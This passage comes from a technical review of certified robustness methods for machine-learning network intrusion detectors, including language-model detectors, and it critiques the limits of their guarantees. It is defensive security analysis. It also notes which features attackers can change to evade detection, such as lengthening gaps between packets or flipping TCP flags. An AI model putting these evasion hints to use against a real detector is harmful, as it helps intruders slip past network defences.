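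An average radius over features can also hide features with weaker guarantees. For one denial-of-service class in ACID, the average radius is 0.186, but the radius is only 0.094 for the longest gap between a client's packets, which an attacker can lengthen by waiting.

Kitsune's inputs are numeric statistics about packet streams, but CADE and ACID use CIC-IDS-2018, whose flow records include the categorical fields protocol and destination port. BARS treats every input as a real number and adds continuous noise to it, so its radii for these fields have the same problem as radii from equal noise. They measure distances between category codes or fractions of a category.

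Wang and colleagues also retrained ACID on noisy records and attacked its FTP class with changes of up to 0.2 per feature. PGD's success rate fell from 100% to 40%, and a stronger attack's fell from 100% to 85%. These drops don't follow from the certificate, because the attacks could change every feature by more than the average certified radius of 0.15.

*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the certified region by using the gradient of the vote as well as the vote itself, and gives radii in L1 and L-infinity as well as L2. For ACID, the average L2 radius was between 0.04% and 7.5% larger than with BARS. For CADE, four of the five gains were below 0.25%. The fifth, for SSH password guessing, was 94%, but the BARS radius there was tiny.

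Huang and colleagues describe converting protocol and service to numbers and scaling them to a continuous range, so their certificates treat these categories as continuous values. They also found ACID most sensitive to the gaps between packets and least sensitive to the lengths of the client's packets, so an attacker should try changing the gaps before trying to pad the packets. Huang and colleagues leave changes to the structure of an input, such as adding or deleting elements, to future work.

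### CertTA: padding, delays and inserted packets together

Inserting a packet is a structural change that random deletion can imitate but noise on a fixed list of packet sizes cannot. Suppose the smoother deletes each packet with probability 0.9, and the detector classifies at least 99% of the thinned copies as malicious. If an attacker inserts k packets, the smoother deletes all of them with probability 0.9ᵏ, and the detector then receives the same kind of thinned copies as before. At least 0.99 × 0.9ᵏ of the votes are therefore "malicious". This lower bound is 53% for six inserted packets and 47% for seven, so the guarantee of a majority vote covers up to six.

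To provide this protection, the smoother deletes all but about one of the running example's ten packets, and the detector has to classify the traffic correctly from what remains. If the deletion probability were only 0.5, the same argument wouldn't cover even one inserted packet.

*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines discrete changes like this with additive ones. Its "multi-modal" smoothing creates copies of a flow that reflect how attackers change it, by padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummy ones. It uses the votes on these copies to derive a region that limits the three kinds of change jointly. A certificate for padding alone would not hold if the attacker also inserted a packet.

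Yan and colleagues tested six traffic classifiers on two datasets, one of them made up of encrypted DNS lookups. Some of the classifiers take flow statistics as input, and others take packet sequences or raw bytes. They generated the adversarial flows with three attacks, including Amoeba, the reinforcement-learning method that PANTS outperformed. They report that their method gives much stronger guarantees than BARS, RS-Del (which is based on random deletion) or Gaussian noise applied equally to all features, and that it loses very little accuracy on unaltered traffic.

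Of the smoothing methods here, CertTA's guarantee comes closest to the attacks that matter because its limits apply to what a sender does to packets. If the detector reads flow statistics, the extractor computes them from the altered packets, so a single delay can change duration, rate and mean gap together and stay within the certified region. But the region is limited in size, and the three kinds of change it allows exclude some feasible attacks, such as switching DNS lookups from UDP to TCP or splitting one connection into several.

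Yan and colleagues add an anomaly detector to deal with the size limit, and they report consistently high defence rates for the combination across different attack strengths. Small changes to a flow stay inside the certified region, and the detector may flag larger ones as abnormal. The detector has no certificate, however, so the guarantee applies only inside the region.

An attack can succeed against a certified detector without disproving its certificate. NetMasquerade, for example, evaded a detection method with certified robustness. If that certificate was sound, the successful flows must have fallen outside the certified regions or started from records that had no certified region.

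### Noise only where the attacker has control

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applies randomized smoothing to two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, that read a flow record as text and output a class. Li adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet counts, flags and ports. These make up 14 of the 25 features in CIC-IDS-2018, 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022. The formula for R stays the same, but the guarantee covers only changes to the features that receive noise.

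The models first need training on noisy records. Without it, they correctly classified and certified 14% to 57% of records at a radius of 0.05 on the first two datasets. With two noisy copies of each training record, that share was 68% to 100%. On RT-IoT2022, the models needed four copies.

The paper's most striking comparison is 76% for traffic-aware noise against 4% for noise on all features. But that baseline used a model trained on the other kind of noise. The table compares traffic-aware smoothing with models trained for noise on all features. The last column gives the share certified against an attacker who can move every controllable feature by up to 0.05:

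| Dataset and model | All features, radius 0.05 | Traffic-aware, radius 0.05 | Traffic-aware, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 57% | 76% | 69% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 64% | 68% | 55% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 99% | 82% | 65% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 58% | 76% | 66% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 52% | 69% | 65% |

The last column requires a larger L2 radius because when k features can each move by ε, the total L2 distance can reach ε√k. For CIC-IDS-2018, this is 0.05 × √14 = 0.187.

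Choosing the attacker's features instead of random ones barely changed the average. When Li certified the models trained with noise on all features, the average was 70% with noise on the attacker's features and 72% with noise on random sets of features of the same size. The reason to prefer the attacker's features is that the certificate then covers changes the attacker can make, which is true only if those features are identified correctly.

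The guarantee is doubtful for categorical features. RT-IoT2022's protocols and services are integer codes, scaled to 0–1. Neighbouring protocols are 0.5 apart, but with 200 copies and σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed 0.456, so no certificate at these settings covers a change of protocol. Neighbouring services, of which there are 66, are only 0.015 apart, so a radius of 0.26 covers changes of up to 16 codes in either direction. The way the services were numbered therefore determines which changes of service the guarantee covers.

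TCP flags show the problem more clearly. Li argues that the certificate is conservative for them, because an attacker with a budget of 0.15 can't flip a flag from 0 to 1. But a real attacker has no such budget and can flip a flag by sending one packet with it set. The same paper lists the flags among the features that an attacker sets directly. A radius of 0.15 says nothing about that attack. (These distances assume flags between 0 and 1, as Li describes them, although the paper also mentions standardising the features.)

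Li leaves out NSL-KDD because one-hot encoding turns its raw features into 122 columns, which makes the attacker's subspace unclear. A tester could treat a column as changeable by the attacker whenever the feature it encodes is, but the certificate would still need a radius of 1.41 to cover a single change from one category to another.

Dependencies between features are the most serious gap. The theorem requires every feature outside the attacker's direct control to stay unchanged. In CIC-IDS-2018, Li classes the mean gap between packets, counted in both directions, as only indirectly controllable, so the method adds no noise to it. If an attacker adds five packets to the running example within the same two seconds, the packet count rises from 10 to 15 and the mean gap falls from 0.22 to 0.14 seconds. The altered record is outside the certified set, however large R is. Li notes that the method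 ignores dependencies among the controllable features, which only makes the certificate more conservative. But dependencies between the controllable features and the others can put ordinary attacks outside the certified set.

Certification is also far too slow for live traffic on a busy network. Certifying between 120 and 168 records at three noise levels took one to two hours, or roughly 7 to 20 seconds per record at each noise level.

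### Sets of labels with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. The detector returns a set of possible labels instead of one, and the set contains the true label at least, say, 95% of the time. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, by the same researcher, applies the method to language-model detectors.

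The method scores each label as 1 minus the probability the model gives it. It computes the score of the true label for 300 calibration records, sorts the scores and takes the 286th smallest as a threshold. For a new record, it returns every label that scores no higher than the threshold. This guarantees at least a 95% chance that the returned labels include the true one, if the new record comes from the same distribution as the calibration records.

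An attack breaks that assumption, so the paper also alters the calibration records. It adds uniform random noise of up to ε to the controllable features, then corrects each record so that its columns agree. The guarantee holds again if the attacker's changes follow the same random process. With ε = 0.15, LLaMA3-8B's coverage on CIC-IDS-2018 was 39% with the ordinary threshold and 95% with the threshold from the altered records.

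The repaired sets may be of little use, though. On CIC-IDS-2018 they contained 4.2 of the five possible labels on average, so an analyst could rarely use them to tell whether a flow was malicious. On HIKARI-2021 most sets had a single label. The 95% figure is also an average over all traffic, and coverage for some rare attack classes was as low as 48%. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised this to 98% on HIKARI-2021.

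Real attackers don't choose their changes at random. In a stronger test, the attacker tried 20 altered versions of each record and kept the one that most reduced the model's confidence in the true label. Coverage on CIC-IDS-2018 fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B. The random-noise guarantee doesn't apply to such an attacker. A second theorem gives an upper bound on the loss of coverage that depends on how far the attack shifts the distribution of scores, but an operator can't know that shift in advance.

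The paper gets its strongest result by using only features that the attacker's changes do not affect. To find them, it alters the controllable features at random, records which other columns the correction step changes, and removes both groups. Five features of RT-IoT2022 remain. In 180 attack attempts, the models' input text was identical before and after the attack, so coverage did not change. When the models used all features, the same attack reduced coverage to below 1%. Restricting the features lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic from over 99% to between 86% and 92%.

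This guarantee is exact, but only for changes that the correction step covers. One of the five remaining features is the flow's duration. In the smoothing study, Li classes the total time between a client's packets as directly controllable on the same dataset, and a flow can't be shorter than that total. A client that waits a minute between two packets therefore changes a feature that the proof treats as beyond the client's control. The other four features describe the server's side of the connection, such as how many packets it sends back, and a client can influence some of those by sending different requests.

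The paper calls its threat model a stress test in feature space and does not claim that packet edits could produce every altered record. Including impossible records only makes a guarantee more demanding. Possible attacks outside the threat model are a greater concern for an operator because the guarantee does not cover them.

### Checking a certified set against working attacks

Researchers need evidence from traffic to show that a certificate covers the right set of changes, because the proof itself can't establish this. They could alter real attacks in many ways, keep the variants that still succeed against a live target, run them through the feature extractor and count how many of the resulting records are inside the certified set for the original record. If 950 of 1,000 working variants were inside, the certificate would cover most of what those attackers can do, whereas with only 30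 inside it would still be true but have little practical value.

Results should be reported separately for each kind of change, since a certified set that contains nearly all padding attacks may contain none that add long pauses. The attacks should also come from people who had no part in choosing the smoothing noise. Any evasion inside the certified set would indicate an error in the proof or the code, apart from the small failure rate that smoothing allows.

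Categories need separate treatment, which would be simple for many attacks. A tester can leave the one-hot columns free of noise and certify the numeric columns separately for each combination of categories that the attacker could use. For the running example, this requires one certificate for each of NSL-KDD's 11 connection flags. The overall guarantee is the smallest of the 11 radii, provided that all 11 votes are for malicious. If each certificate has a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 1.1%.

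Any such test should also report false alarms, including those caused by abstentions. A smoothed detector abstains when no label has a clear majority. With traffic-aware noise, LLaMA3-8B abstained on 8% of the CIC-IDS-2018 records. If the abstention rate were the same for benign traffic and an operator treated abstentions as alerts, abstentions alone would cause about eight false alarms per attack when there is one attack for every hundred benign flows.
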